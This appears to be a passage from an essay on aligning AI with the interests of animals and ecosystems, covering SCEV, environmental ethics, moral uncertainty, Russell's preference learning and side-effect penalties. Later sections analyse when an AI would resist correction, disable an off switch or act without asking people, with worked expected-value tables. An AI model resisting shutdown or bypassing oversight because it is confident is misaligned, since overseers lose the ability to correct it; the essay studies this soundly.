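Yudkowsky's approach to distant wishes offers a sensible compromise. He thinks the more distant a wish is, the less it should count, but that its weight as a reason to do something should fall much faster than its weight as a reason not to. An AI could then treat the squirrel's wish not to suffer as a strong objection, while giving almost no weight to any plans for the planet that it extrapolated from the squirrel. For simple animals, SCEV would then amount to little more than protection from suffering. The AI would again have to compare the strength of a squirrel's feelings with a person's, the problem that made welfare so hard to add up.

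The modelling could itself cause harm if the models can suffer. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an AI could predict a person accurately only by running a simulation so detailed that it became a person. A simulation of a squirrel could likewise become sentient, and SCEV would require models of an enormous number of animals. Designers could forbid models that feel anything, but this might make the predictions less accurate.

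### Predators, fairness and simplicity

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the base. One is that people could be wrong to think other mammals matter, and including them might make the mistake permanent. Moret replies that if there is a real chance a being matters, that is a reason to include it. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument, on its own, would also allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only their own wishes.

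He also worries that animals might have wishes that people would regret including. They might outvote humans and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. Moret considers a milder version, in which predators' wishes make the AI violent. He answers that the AI would also count the victims' wishes, and that a wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest wish any being can have. He calls the remaining risk negligible and the risk from CEV non-negligible, but gives no estimate of either.

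Moret's answer also depends on how the AI settles disagreements. In one method that Yudkowsky discusses, based on a proposal by Nick Bostrom, members of the base bargain over what to do. If they fail to agree, the AI picks a member at random to be dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of members would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everyone else. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for leaving the others alone. This could happen with only humans in the base, but admitting many unfamiliar kinds of mind could make members like these more likely.

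Yudkowsky's main objection is that some people care about animals and others do not, and he thinks it would be unfair for the designers to take sides. People who care could use their own share of influence to protect animals. Moret replies that fairness applies to everyone the AI affects, including animals. If past generations had chosen the base by what powerful people found acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans. Yudkowsky includes infants and isolated tribes partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, but many animals will live in it too.

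Finally, Yudkowsky argues that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people can easily agree on. Moret answers that simplicity does not make a proposal better, since extrapolating one person's wishes would be simpler still. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the boundary is obvious, because rich people might want votes in proportion to their present influence, and parents of large families might want votes for future generations. Still, it is much easier to tell who is human than who is sentient, so designers could apply Yudkowsky's boundary with far fewer disputes.

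### Near misses, reversed signs and backlash

Moret does not conclude that anyone should build SCEV. He claims only that there are strong reasons for it, which other reasons might outweigh.

One of his doubts concerns near misses, in which an AI's values are almost right. Brian Tomasik warns on his website, Reducing Suffering, that such an AI could cause astronomical suffering. An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no interest in making more beings that can feel. Moret imagines an AI that follows SCEV and creates huge numbers of digital minds because their interests count, but fails to recognise some of their suffering. A less ambitious goal would make this accident less likely, because the AI would have less reason to create the minds.

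An even worse accident would be a programming error that put a minus sign in front of the goal, so that the AI tried to make the score as low as possible. A reversed paperclip goal would only make the AI avoid or destroy paperclips, but reversed SCEV would make it do whatever sentient beings would most hate. A small accident of this kind happened in 2019, when OpenAI researchers reversed the reward while training GPT-2, an early language model, and it learned to write the sexually explicit text that they had told human raters to score lowest. The researchers could stop the training and fix the error. Designers of a more powerful AI could store its goal in a form that no single error could reverse.

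A reversed CEV would also be horrific for humans and any animals they cared about, so the danger counts against all goals that capture very precisely what matters, though SCEV would expose more beings to it. The danger also weakens Moret's argument from s-risks. If a small chance of astronomical suffering is a strong reason to reject CEV, then a small chance of a reversed SCEV is a strong reason to reject SCEV. Nobody has reliable estimates of either probability.

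Moret also worries that if powerful people already favoured CEV, trying to replace it with SCEV might provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off than if nobody had tried. Yudkowsky suggests having a "Last Judge" check the outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. If SCEV had such a judge, they would presumably be human and could reject the outcome because it gave animals too much.

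## Where would the four theories give an AI opposite orders?

Under SCEV, a squirrel would have a say in what an AI did, but the forest it lives in would matter only as far as sentient beings cared about it. Many environmentalists would object. In the early 1980s, philosophers who wanted to extend moral concern beyond humans disagreed about where to extend it, and some of these disagreements looked academic at the time because nobody could have acted on them.

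### The quarrel over animals and ecosystems

In his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation*, Callicott described a debate with three sides. Traditional moralists value humans, animal liberationists value every being that can suffer, and followers of Leopold value the natural community as a whole. Callicott thought the first two groups had more in common with each other than with the third, since both look for value in individuals and disagree only about which ones. By Leopold's standard, honey bees deserve more attention than rabbits or moles, because an ecosystem depends more on the bees.

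Callicott also denied that pain is bad in itself, calling it "primarily information". A wolf learns from her sore feet how hard she is running, and a hiker learns from the pain of a sprained ankle how much weight it will bear. Because pain and death are part of how nature works, he accused animal liberationists of a "life-loathing" philosophy. His argument explains why animals are better off being able to feel pain. It gives much less reason to think the pain itself is harmless, since a caribou that wolves are already eating can't use the information.

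Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, concluded that nobody could consistently be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist. An environmentalist would sacrifice individual animals to preserve an ecosystem, while an animal liberationist must be willing to sacrifice the ecosystem to save the animals.

In *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998), Jamieson tried to reconcile sentientism with ecocentrism. He gave primary value to sentient beings and derivative value, which can still be very great, to things that matter because of their place in sentient lives. People value a great painting for its own sake, although its importance ultimately depends on its relation to people, and Jamieson thought a sentientist could value a forest in the same way. Callicott, an ecocentrist, also moved closer to sentientism. In 1980 he had predicted that a vegetarian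 humanity would be an ecological catastrophe, because the population would grow to eat the extra food. By 1995, as Jamieson reports, he thought the land ethic favoured a vegetarian diet.

### Four cases

In the table, we assume that the sentientist AI maximises total welfare, the biocentrist AI follows Taylor's duties, and the ecocentrist AI protects and restores ecosystems. The fourth AI follows Floridi's information ethics by weighing gains in information against losses.

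| Case | Sentientist | Biocentrist | Ecocentrist | Information ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats threaten rare seabirds on an island | Depends on the animals' welfare; contraceptives are better than poison | Probably spare the rats and help the birds another way | Remove the rats, by poison if necessary | Probably remove the rats if the birds live nowhere else |
| Wolves kill deer | Prevent it, if this reduces suffering overall | Do not interfere | Protect the wolves | Unclear, since every death is a loss but so is a world without wolves |
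| A planet has no life | Bring life only if the resulting animals would live well | No duty to bring life | Ecocentrists disagree | Probably bring life, if it adds more than it destroys |
| Computers running happy digital minds could replace a forest | Replace the forest | Keep the forest | Keep the forest | Depends on how the AI measures information |

Conservationists have cleared rats from hundreds of islands, usually with a poison that causes internal bleeding over several days. An ecocentrist AI would accept this to save a species of seabird. Sagoff points out that a whale does not acquire new rights when its species becomes endangered, and a biocentrist or sentientist would say the same of a seabird. The disagreement is therefore about whether a species has value beyond that of its individual members.

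The sentientist AI's answer would depend partly on whether a rat's life is worth living, because poison kills the rats now on the island and also prevents all the later rats that would have lived and died there. Taylor's duties conflict, because people may not harm the rats but owe the birds compensation if sailors brought the rats to the island.

**Suffering in the wild.** Sagoff cites estimates that a mouse may have 1,000 young in her lifetime and a cod a million or more. If the population is stable, on average only two survive to replace their parents. The rest die of hunger, cold, disease or predation, usually early. Sagoff argues that anyone who takes animal suffering seriously must worry more about nature than about farms. He suggests leaving out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heating animals' dens, turning national parks into well-run farms and feeding birds soya protein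 that looks and smells like worms.

Sagoff expected environmentalists to find these suggestions absurd, but argued that a utilitarian like Singer had to take them seriously. In 1984, a utilitarian could reply that such projects would cost too much and probably do more harm than good. A powerful AI might be able to carry them out cheaply and predict their effects, which would remove both objections.

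A sentientist who believes in rights could also reply, with Regan, that a wolf is not a moral agent and so cannot violate a deer's rights. Sagoff answers that basic rights include a right to subsistence, which requires people to feed the starving where they can. If animals have that right too, an AI would have to feed starving deer even if it left the wolves alone. The dispute is over whether suffering is bad whatever causes it, or only when someone is responsible for it.

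**Life on a barren planet.** A barren planet has no animals to hurt and no organisms to respect, so the main question is whether its lack of life is a loss that an AI should remedy. Taylor's duties protect organisms that exist, whereas Mautner wants as much living matter as possible. Ecocentrists are similarly divided. A paper that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists among its related research argues for "ecocentric space expansion", but Rolston has argued that lifeless worlds can deserve protection for what natural forces have made there.

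For a sentientist, microbes on Mars would matter only if they eventually evolved into animals. If those animals bred like mice and cod, most of them would die young. A negative utilitarian AI would therefore sterilise every spacecraft, while a classical utilitarian AI might accept the early deaths if the survivors' lives were good enough.

If the planet already has microbes, Taylor's duty of non-interference would require an AI to leave them alone. But the NASA scientist Christopher McKay has argued that people should help any Martian life to flourish. An AI that was unsure could wait, since it could bring life later but might never be able to remove it. An AI that maximised kilogram-years of life would have reason not to wait, because every year of delay would reduce the total.

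Suppose an AI must choose between keeping a forest and replacing it with computers that run digital minds. The forest's animals have a total welfare of 1 million units a year, and the digital minds would have 1 billion if they can feel. Even if the chance that they can feel is only 1%, their expected welfare is 10 million units a year, ten times the animals' total. A sentientist AI would therefore clear the forest if it assumes that a larger amount of good can replace a smaller one, no matter who enjoys it. A sentientist who gave each animal a right to life would reject that assumption, as Taylor does for all organisms.

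Jamieson's derivative value would give the forest limited protection. If the digital minds were just as happy with a simulated forest, or had no interest in forests, the real one would no longer play much of a part in the lives of sentient beings.

### Does the agreement last?

The theories agree about a lot today. Jamieson notes that environmentalists and animal liberationists both oppose people who poison rivers, drive whales to extinction or clear rainforest for cattle. Biocentrists would oppose them too, and Floridi's null law also forbids pointless destruction.

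Much of this agreement depends on what people can currently do. Protecting a forest is usually a good way to protect its animals, because nobody can offer them anything better. An AI able to remake whole environments could improve animal welfare without protecting the forest, by moving the animals to a comfortable enclosure or replacing them with others that never felt hunger.

Callicott condemned factory farming in 1980 as strongly as the animal liberationists did, but mainly because it turns living things into parts of a machine. If an AI bred chickens that enjoyed life in small cages, a utilitarian who had objected to the suffering might withdraw the objection, but Callicott would not.

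Under all four theories, an AI should still not destroy a forest for no reason. But an AI that maximises a total nearly always has a reason, since it can use the land and materials for something that scores higher. This agreement would last longer among AIs that followed duties or had limited goals.

### Taking an average of the theories

Designers who did not know which theory was right could give an AI some credence, or degree of confidence, in each. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends an action. The AI multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total:

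EC(a) = Σ cₜ × Vₜ(a),

where cₜ is the AI's credence in theory t and Vₜ(a) is the score that t gives to action a. Gamblers use the same calculation when they multiply each prize by its probability.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows how a theory that an AI almost completely rejects can determine what it does. A firefighting robot can reach only one of two rooms. It sees one collapsed person in the right-hand room. The left-hand room is behind a closed door and has a 50% chance of containing four people, so the expected number saved there is two. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left-hand room, and 1% in a theory that makes it an extremely serious duty to save the person it can see.

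| Choice | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory in which it has 99% credence. With two theories and two options, the theory with 1% credence determines the choice whenever the difference between its scores for the two options is more than 99 times as large as the other theory's. Here it is 9,000 times as large. Szabo and colleagues call this problem fanaticism, and prove that it can arise however small the credence is, if the stakes are large enough.

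The four theories make fanaticism especially likely because some versions put no upper limit on value. Suppose an AI could replace a forest with digital minds. It has 99% credence in theories on which losing the forest scores −100, and 1% in total utilitarianism, on which the digital minds score 1 million. The expected score of replacing the forest is 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 9,901, compared with zero for leaving it alone. A more powerful AI could build more minds, which would make the imbalance larger.

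The method also assumes that the scores share a scale. An ecocentrist could ask why the forest's loss is −100 and not −100 million, and there may be no correct answer. Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons between theories are possible (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*).

### Repairs and what they cost

Szabo and colleagues propose discarding extreme scores before averaging. If the robot ignores up to 10% of its credence at each end, it drops the duty-based theory and goes left. This works against theories whose combined credence is no more than the amount trimmed. The drawback is that an AI could ignore a 10% credence that it was about to commit an atrocity.

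Another of their methods ranks actions by their median score, weighted by credence, and avoids fanaticism completely. But any theory with more than half the credence then determines the ranking alone. An AI with 51% credence in sentientism would replace the forest for a tiny gain in welfare, even if the other 49% of its credence was in theories on which this would be a catastrophe.

Designers could also rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread, or tell the AI to follow whichever theory it finds most likely. Neither method requires a common scale. But Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that either method can recommend a series of choices that every theory the AI takes seriously ranks as worse, in expectation, than the opposite choices.

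Bostrom (2009) suggested, as a kind of metaphor, imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates can bargain, so a small group of them might win on the issue they care about most by giving way on others. They could not win everything just by claiming that the stakes were enormous.

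Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the AI's resources equal to the AI's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal. The best deal maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have had without a deal.

Suppose an AI gives equal credence to ecocentrism and total utilitarianism, and controls 50 square kilometres of forest and 50 of desert. Per square kilometre protected, the ecocentrist scores forest at 4 and desert at 1. The utilitarian wants the land for digital minds, and scores each square kilometre used this way at 1 for forest and 2 for sunny desert.

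| Division | Ecocentrist's score | Utilitarian's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half the forest and half the desert | 125 | 75 |
| The ecocentrist takes the forest and the utilitarian takes the desert | 200 | 100 |

The second division gives gains of 75 and 25. Their product is 1,875, and no division has a larger one. If the utilitarian's scores were all a million times larger, every product would be too, so the representatives would still choose the same division. They therefore don't need a common scale, and neither can take over by claiming higher stakes. If the utilitarian had only 1% credence, it would start with 1% of the land.

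Bargaining is harder when the AI cannot divide what it controls. For example, if it removes half the rats, the rest will breed until the island is full again. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the AI's credence in it. In one of their examples, this would mean a 10% chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One of the three co-authors finds such randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The AI could instead choose whatever the lottery was most likely to select, but then the theory with the most credence would often decide the outcome alone.

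The result can also depend on whether the AI considers its decisions separately or together. An ecocentrist might give up the island to save the forest, but only if the AI dealt with both in one negotiation. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that people should consider together everything they can decide on now, which for a human is much less than a lifetime of choices. A powerful AI might plan for centuries, so its imaginary representatives could divide the whole future in a single deal.

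## Would an AI aligned with human wishes protect non-humans anyway?

A moral parliament inside an AI could produce a compromise between ecocentrism and utilitarianism that nobody outside it would accept. Gabriel notes that anyone who relies on such a parliament must still convince equally reasonable people who give the theories different credences. Many AI researchers avoid choosing a moral theory by aiming at what people want. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that technical proposals often assume that human preferences are the target. People want many animals and wild places to do well, so an AI that served human preferences might protect non-humans without any theory of non-human value.

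### How a chicken could influence an AI

Suppose a farmer asks an AI to design a shed that will produce as much chicken meat as possible. Gabriel lists six things designers could align an AI with.

| What the AI follows | When the chickens' welfare would affect the design |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Only if the farmer mentions it |
| Expressed intentions | If the farmer meant the birds to be healthy without saying so |
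| Revealed preferences | If the farmer has paid for better conditions in the past |
| Informed preferences | If the farmer would want better conditions after learning how the birds live |
| Interests | If healthy birds are good for the farmer, or if the designers count the birds' interests too |
| Values | If the farmer or society believes that the birds' suffering matters |

Gabriel thinks an AI that follows interests could overlook the intrinsic value of the environment, while one that follows values could consider both the environment and animal welfare. But he adds that, in practice, an AI can only follow people's beliefs about value, so how it treats chickens would still depend on what people believe about them.

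Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the model to write answers the program scores highly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technique isn't tied to any particular set of values. A model could learn concern for chickens if its raters preferred answers that showed it. But a rater who compares two recipes for roast chicken will probably judge them on clarity and taste, so the bird's life won't affect the score.

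Developers can also write principles and have the model criticise its own answers against them, which produces better examples for further training. A principle against causing harm could cover chickens, but Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* argues that "harm" usually means harm to people, institutions or property, and that leaving animals out is a moral choice rather than a technical one.

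Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, also ask what "harmlessness" should protect. They propose five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. All five are conditions for human existence. An AI that followed them would protect the environment so that future generations could live in it. It would therefore protect the climate and the soil, but probably not the Devil's Hole pupfish.

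Few people who write AI ethics principles seem to consider animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found that only one of the 72 AI ethics statements they reviewed discussed animals, and it came from the Serbian government. None of the 77 courses they checked discussed animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that animal welfare still gets little attention in training, especially in the later stages, when developers shape a model's behaviour.

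### Machines that learn what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed an approach meant to work even for machines much more intelligent than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

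Behaviour includes the traces people leave behind. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines an alien who visits Earth while everyone is on holiday. The alien finds vases in the middle of tables and can work out that people do not want them to fall. It might also find a nature reserve and conclude that people like cranes, then find a shed built for tens of thousands of chickens and conclude that people care much less about chickens.

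Under Russell's first principle, an AI should care about animals exactly as much as people do. If it cared more, it would sometimes have to overrule people for the animals' sake, and Russell holds that machines are not entitled to pursue objectives of their own. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he says that humans pursued their aims largely at the expense of monkeys and gorillas, and that it would be "really dumb" to build machines that could do the same to us.

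The gorillas' history is also good evidence for the other side, because it shows what can happen to animals whose fate depends entirely on how much people care about them.

### Why human wishes might be enough

Most people already care about animals to some extent, as the Swedish survey found. They also need insects to pollinate crops and wetlands to absorb floods. An AI that understood this dependence better than people do could protect many ecosystems purely for human benefit.

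An AI's uncertainty about what people value would also help protect non-humans. Russell cites research showing that a machine with this uncertainty will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. Such an AI would leave the pupfish alone until it had learned whether anyone would miss it. The same caution might also make it leave factory farms as they are.

People might also care more about animals if they knew more and thought longer, as supporters of CEV hope. A very capable AI could also make it easier to be kind to animals by inventing cheap substitutes for meat. The announcement of a debate on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, cites two writers who expect AI to transform the economy so much that factory farming disappears (*Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week*).

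In March 2026, the EA Forum held a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organiser's favourite posts mostly expressed doubt about the statement. Hannah McKay argued that even AGI might not solve the problem of growing meat without animals, and Simon Eckerström Liedholm, writing about wild animals, argued for a 30% chance that the statement is true (*Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*).

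### Why they might not be

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. An AI that learned from behaviour would have to decide whether this reflects what people want or a mistake they would like to correct.

Russell says in the Future of Life Institute interview that a machine must allow for human limits, including short-sightedness and weakness of will. His example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to AlphaGo in 2016. An AI that treated his moves as perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. A shopper who disapproves of cages but buys the cheapest eggs may have made a similar mistake, or may just care more about the price. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so an AI could not work out from egg sales alone which explanation is right.

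People also tend to care most about what is familiar or appealing. Many people who would never harm a dog eat pigs, and pandas attract more sympathy than eels. Gabriel sees a similar problem with future people, since present people probably care less about them the further away in time they are. He therefore prefers to base the protection of future people on their own value. The same reasoning would apply to shrimp and digital minds, which few people have strong feelings about.

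Even people who love animals may not want what is best for them. Moret fears they might fill other planets with suffering wildlife. One contributor to the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, held during the debate, suggested that people indifferent to wild animals might limit the animals' spread, which could be much better for animal welfare. The next contributor replied that people could still come to want an end to animal exploitation without caring about total welfare.

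Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* that the risks justify a direct safeguard. In their view, people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, so AI companies have strong moral reasons to give their systems at least a "basic level of concern" for animal welfare. They also recommend policies for companies and governments. Their argument doesn't depend on animals mattering as much as humans. If the AI could spare thousands of birds from heat stress by slightly altering the ventilation in the farmer's shed, at almost no cost, it should at least suggest the change.

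How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a significant cost. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, Tse, Moret and colleagues explain that they wrote "basic" for practical reasons and did not mean it as a limit in principle. They agree that how much concern an AI should have can depend on its purpose. An AI that runs a poultry farm might need much more than one that suggests recipes. But someone who accepted basic concern as a modest compromise might worry about being asked to accept more later.

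### May anyone impose an ethic on everyone?

Gabriel argues that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about what has value, even if someone discovers the truth. An AI built on one moral theory would impose it on everyone who disagreed, and if the AI were powerful enough, this could become a form of domination. This objection applies to all four theories of non-human value, and most strongly to information ethics, since few people believe that a database has intrinsic value.

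Gabriel would rather look for principles that people could accept, each for their own reasons. One source is human rights, which have support in many cultures. Another is the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, social position or moral beliefs. A third is voting and other ways of combining people's views.

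As they stand, none of the three procedures gives animals a say. Human rights protect humans, and animals can't vote. People behind the veil of ignorance forget almost everything about themselves, but Gabriel writes that "they would still know that they were people".

Defenders of animals, including Moret in arguing for SCEV, reply that an AI owes moral consideration to everyone it affects. Farmed chickens have no moral theory for an AI to override, but it can still ruin their lives. Counting only humans is also a contested moral view, and animals would bear the consequences if an AI adopted it.

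The reply weakens the objection but doesn't settle whom designers should include. A biocentrist would say that draining a marsh affects the sedges, and Floridi might say that it affects the stones too. If the veil also hid people's species, and everyone had an equal chance of being any human or insect, the odds of being an insect would be more than a billion to one. People behind it might design a world for insects, unless they doubted that insects can feel.

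AI companies also have a practical reason to be cautious about adding concern for animals because campaigners ask for it. The meat industry could then ask for its own values to be included, and it has more money. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to choose the goals that an AI helps them pursue, because an AI with a hidden view of the good life could push people towards it. This approach protects a farmer from the developers' opinions, but it doesn't protect the farmer's chickens if the farmer's goals harm them.

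Laws against animal cruelty offer a better model. Many countries ban dogfighting over the objections of people who enjoy it, and hardly anyone calls this domination. Voters can accept such a law without agreeing on why animals matter. The basic concern for animals that Tse, Moret and colleagues recommend could win similar support, whereas a goal of maximising living matter could not. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a much stronger objection to making one of the four theories an AI's final goal than to giving animals some protection.

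### Would the AI let people correct it?

Designers will make mistakes, so it matters whether an AI would let people change its goal. Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and resist people who might stop it from achieving that objective. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence of what they want.

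Suppose an AI is considering whether to drain a marsh. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would give people 10 units of what they want, and a 40% chance that it would cost them 10. If it acts without asking, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and people stop it whenever the plan is bad, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan, then

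E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of letting well-informed people decide, and the right side is the value of the best choice the AI can make on its own. On average, asking such people is never worse than the AI choosing alone, as long as the asking itself has no downside.

If the AI instead cares only about cranes and has the same uncertainty about how draining the marsh would affect them, the result depends on how well people judge what is good for cranes.

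| The AI's goal | Expected gain if it acts without asking | Expected gain if it lets people decide |
|---|---|---|
| What people want, and people know what they want | 2 | 6 |
| What is good for cranes, and people's decisions are right half the time | 2 | 1 |
| What is good for cranes, and people's decisions are right 90% of the time | 2 | 5 |
| A fixed measure of human happiness, with a certain gain of 10, and people approve half the time | 10 | 5 |

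In the second row, people are right no more often than chance, so the AI acts without asking them. In the third, they are good judges of cranes, so the AI asks them. In this example, asking is worthwhile whenever people are right more than 60% of the time. The last row shows that a human-centred goal can have the same problem. An AI that is certain its plan will raise measured happiness gains nothing by listening to people who might refuse.

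An AI with any goal, human or non-human, can therefore resist correction if it is sure of itself or distrusts people's judgement. But human preferences have an advantage as a target, because people usually know more about their own wishes than about cranes. The advantage is smaller if the AI aims at what is good for people whether or not they want it.

Even Russell's AI may have less reason to ask people as it learns more. If it became certain that they wanted the marsh drained but expected them to refuse by mistake 5% of the time, asking would reduce the expected gain from 10 to 9.5. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell points out that people also want to make their own decisions. An AI that satisfied human preferences would therefore have a lasting reason to leave some decisions to them. An AI that cared only about cranes would have reason to accept human control only because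 people might know something useful, keep the power stations running or be able to punish it, and these reasons would weaken as it became more capable.

People would also notice some mistakes sooner under a human-centred goal, mainly those that hurt humans. They can complain, protest or vote if an AI misjudges what they want, but nobody may ever find out if it misjudges what shrimp feel. Even people who are harmed do not always complain. Russell argues that social media algorithms have changed users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, and a user whose preferences have changed may see nothing wrong. An AI that neglected shrimp because people did would also face few complaints.

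Human control can also work against animals. *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be ...*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that developers who can inspect a model's values could discover that it puts animals above its users' wishes and train it not to. But the post adds that an AI humans couldn't correct would probably kill everyone anyway.

### Would human values last?

Some people think human-centred values are less reliable in the long run. They doubt that values imposed from outside would survive once AIs began to redesign themselves, and would rather look for values that AIs had their own reasons to keep. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that intelligent systems naturally resist control, so people will eventually have to negotiate with AIs rather than impose alignment on them.

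One possible rule is to protect all sentient beings. If some AIs can feel, each of them has a reason to support this rule, because stronger AIs might one day exclude it from a narrower one. The rule would also protect humans and animals such as cranes.

It is doubtful that an AI would drift away from a goal of serving people. An AI with that goal has a reason to make sure that any improved version of itself keeps it, since a version with another goal would serve people less well. Goals may therefore last a long time, which is partly why a wrong one is dangerous. If goals do drift, perhaps because an AI makes errors when it rewrites itself, a less human-centred goal could drift just as easily. Ecocentrism would also come from outside if engineers programmed it into an AI, just as a human-centred goal would.

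Another weakness of the rule for sentient beings is that it appeals only to sentient AIs that fear losing their power, and even they could agree to protect only beings that can bargain or fight back. Humans can also become weak and dependent, yet this hasn't led them to protect every sentient being. The rule would protect a marsh only for the sake of the animals in it.

An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) considers what might happen if AIs worked out the correct values for themselves. It warns that they might realise "we do not matter at all" and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose, although optimists assume they would be friendly. There is no guarantee that this purpose would include non-humans either.

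## Can non-human interests limit an AI without being its goal?

Laws against animal cruelty limit how people may treat animals without requiring anyone to devote their life to them. A farmer can grow wheat and never think about dogs, provided he isn't cruel to them. An AI could likewise serve an ordinary human purpose while respecting limits that protect cranes or marshes.

### Four ways to include a value

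Suppose an AI runs a dam upstream of a marsh where cranes nest. Its job is to supply a town with water and electricity. The AI's designers could make it account for the cranes in four ways.

| How the cranes enter | What the AI does | What the designers must specify |
|---|---|---|
| As the quantity it maximises | Runs the dam entirely for the cranes | A measure of crane welfare that stays accurate however hard the AI pushes it |
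| As one weighted aim among several | Trades electricity against cranes | The measure, and how much electricity a crane is worth |
| As a limit | Never draws the marsh below a set water level | Where the line is, and what to do in a drought when every option crosses it |
| As a represented interest | Submits its plans to someone who speaks for the cranes | Who speaks, what they can demand and who checks them |

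Setting a limit takes less knowledge than setting a goal. To set a limit that protects cranes, the designers must find out the water level at which the nests fail, but they don't need to know how valuable a ten-thousandth crane would be.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can't list every nest and beetle that an AI might harm. In the late 2010s, researchers looked for a general penalty that would discourage damage without a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the AI's ordinary reward:

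total reward = task reward − β × d,

where d measures how far the AI has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. An AI can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, whereas saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for the vase. Strictly speaking, this makes the penalty a weighted aim that imitates a limit. With a large enough task reward, the AI would still accept any amount of damage.

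Relative reachability measures d by asking which states of the world the AI could still bring about. R(x; y) is 1 if the AI can be sure of getting from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't get there at all. (In some versions the score also falls with the number of steps needed.) The penalty is the average loss over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a reserve has ten possible states, all reachable at the baseline. If draining the marsh puts six of them out of reach for ever, d is 0.6. If felling an old tree puts only one out of reach, d is 0.1. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the AI could restore the baseline, would give both actions the maximum penalty of 1.

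Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation. The designers give the AI a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have given the AI. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an AI that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything.

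### What the experiments found

The early tests used tiny simulated worlds. Turner and his co-authors used five, most of them designed by other researchers. Each contained a tempting mistake, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off switch. An agent without a penalty made three of these mistakes. An agent using the version of relative reachability they tested made two, and one using attainable utility preservation made none. But when they set the penalty's weight above 1, the agent never reached its goal.

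*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests an agent that is penalized for side effects in SafeLife, a game in which living cells grow and die by simple rules. Depending on the task, the agent did between 28% and about 75% as much damage as an agent without the penalty. With a heavy penalty, it stopped moving altogether.

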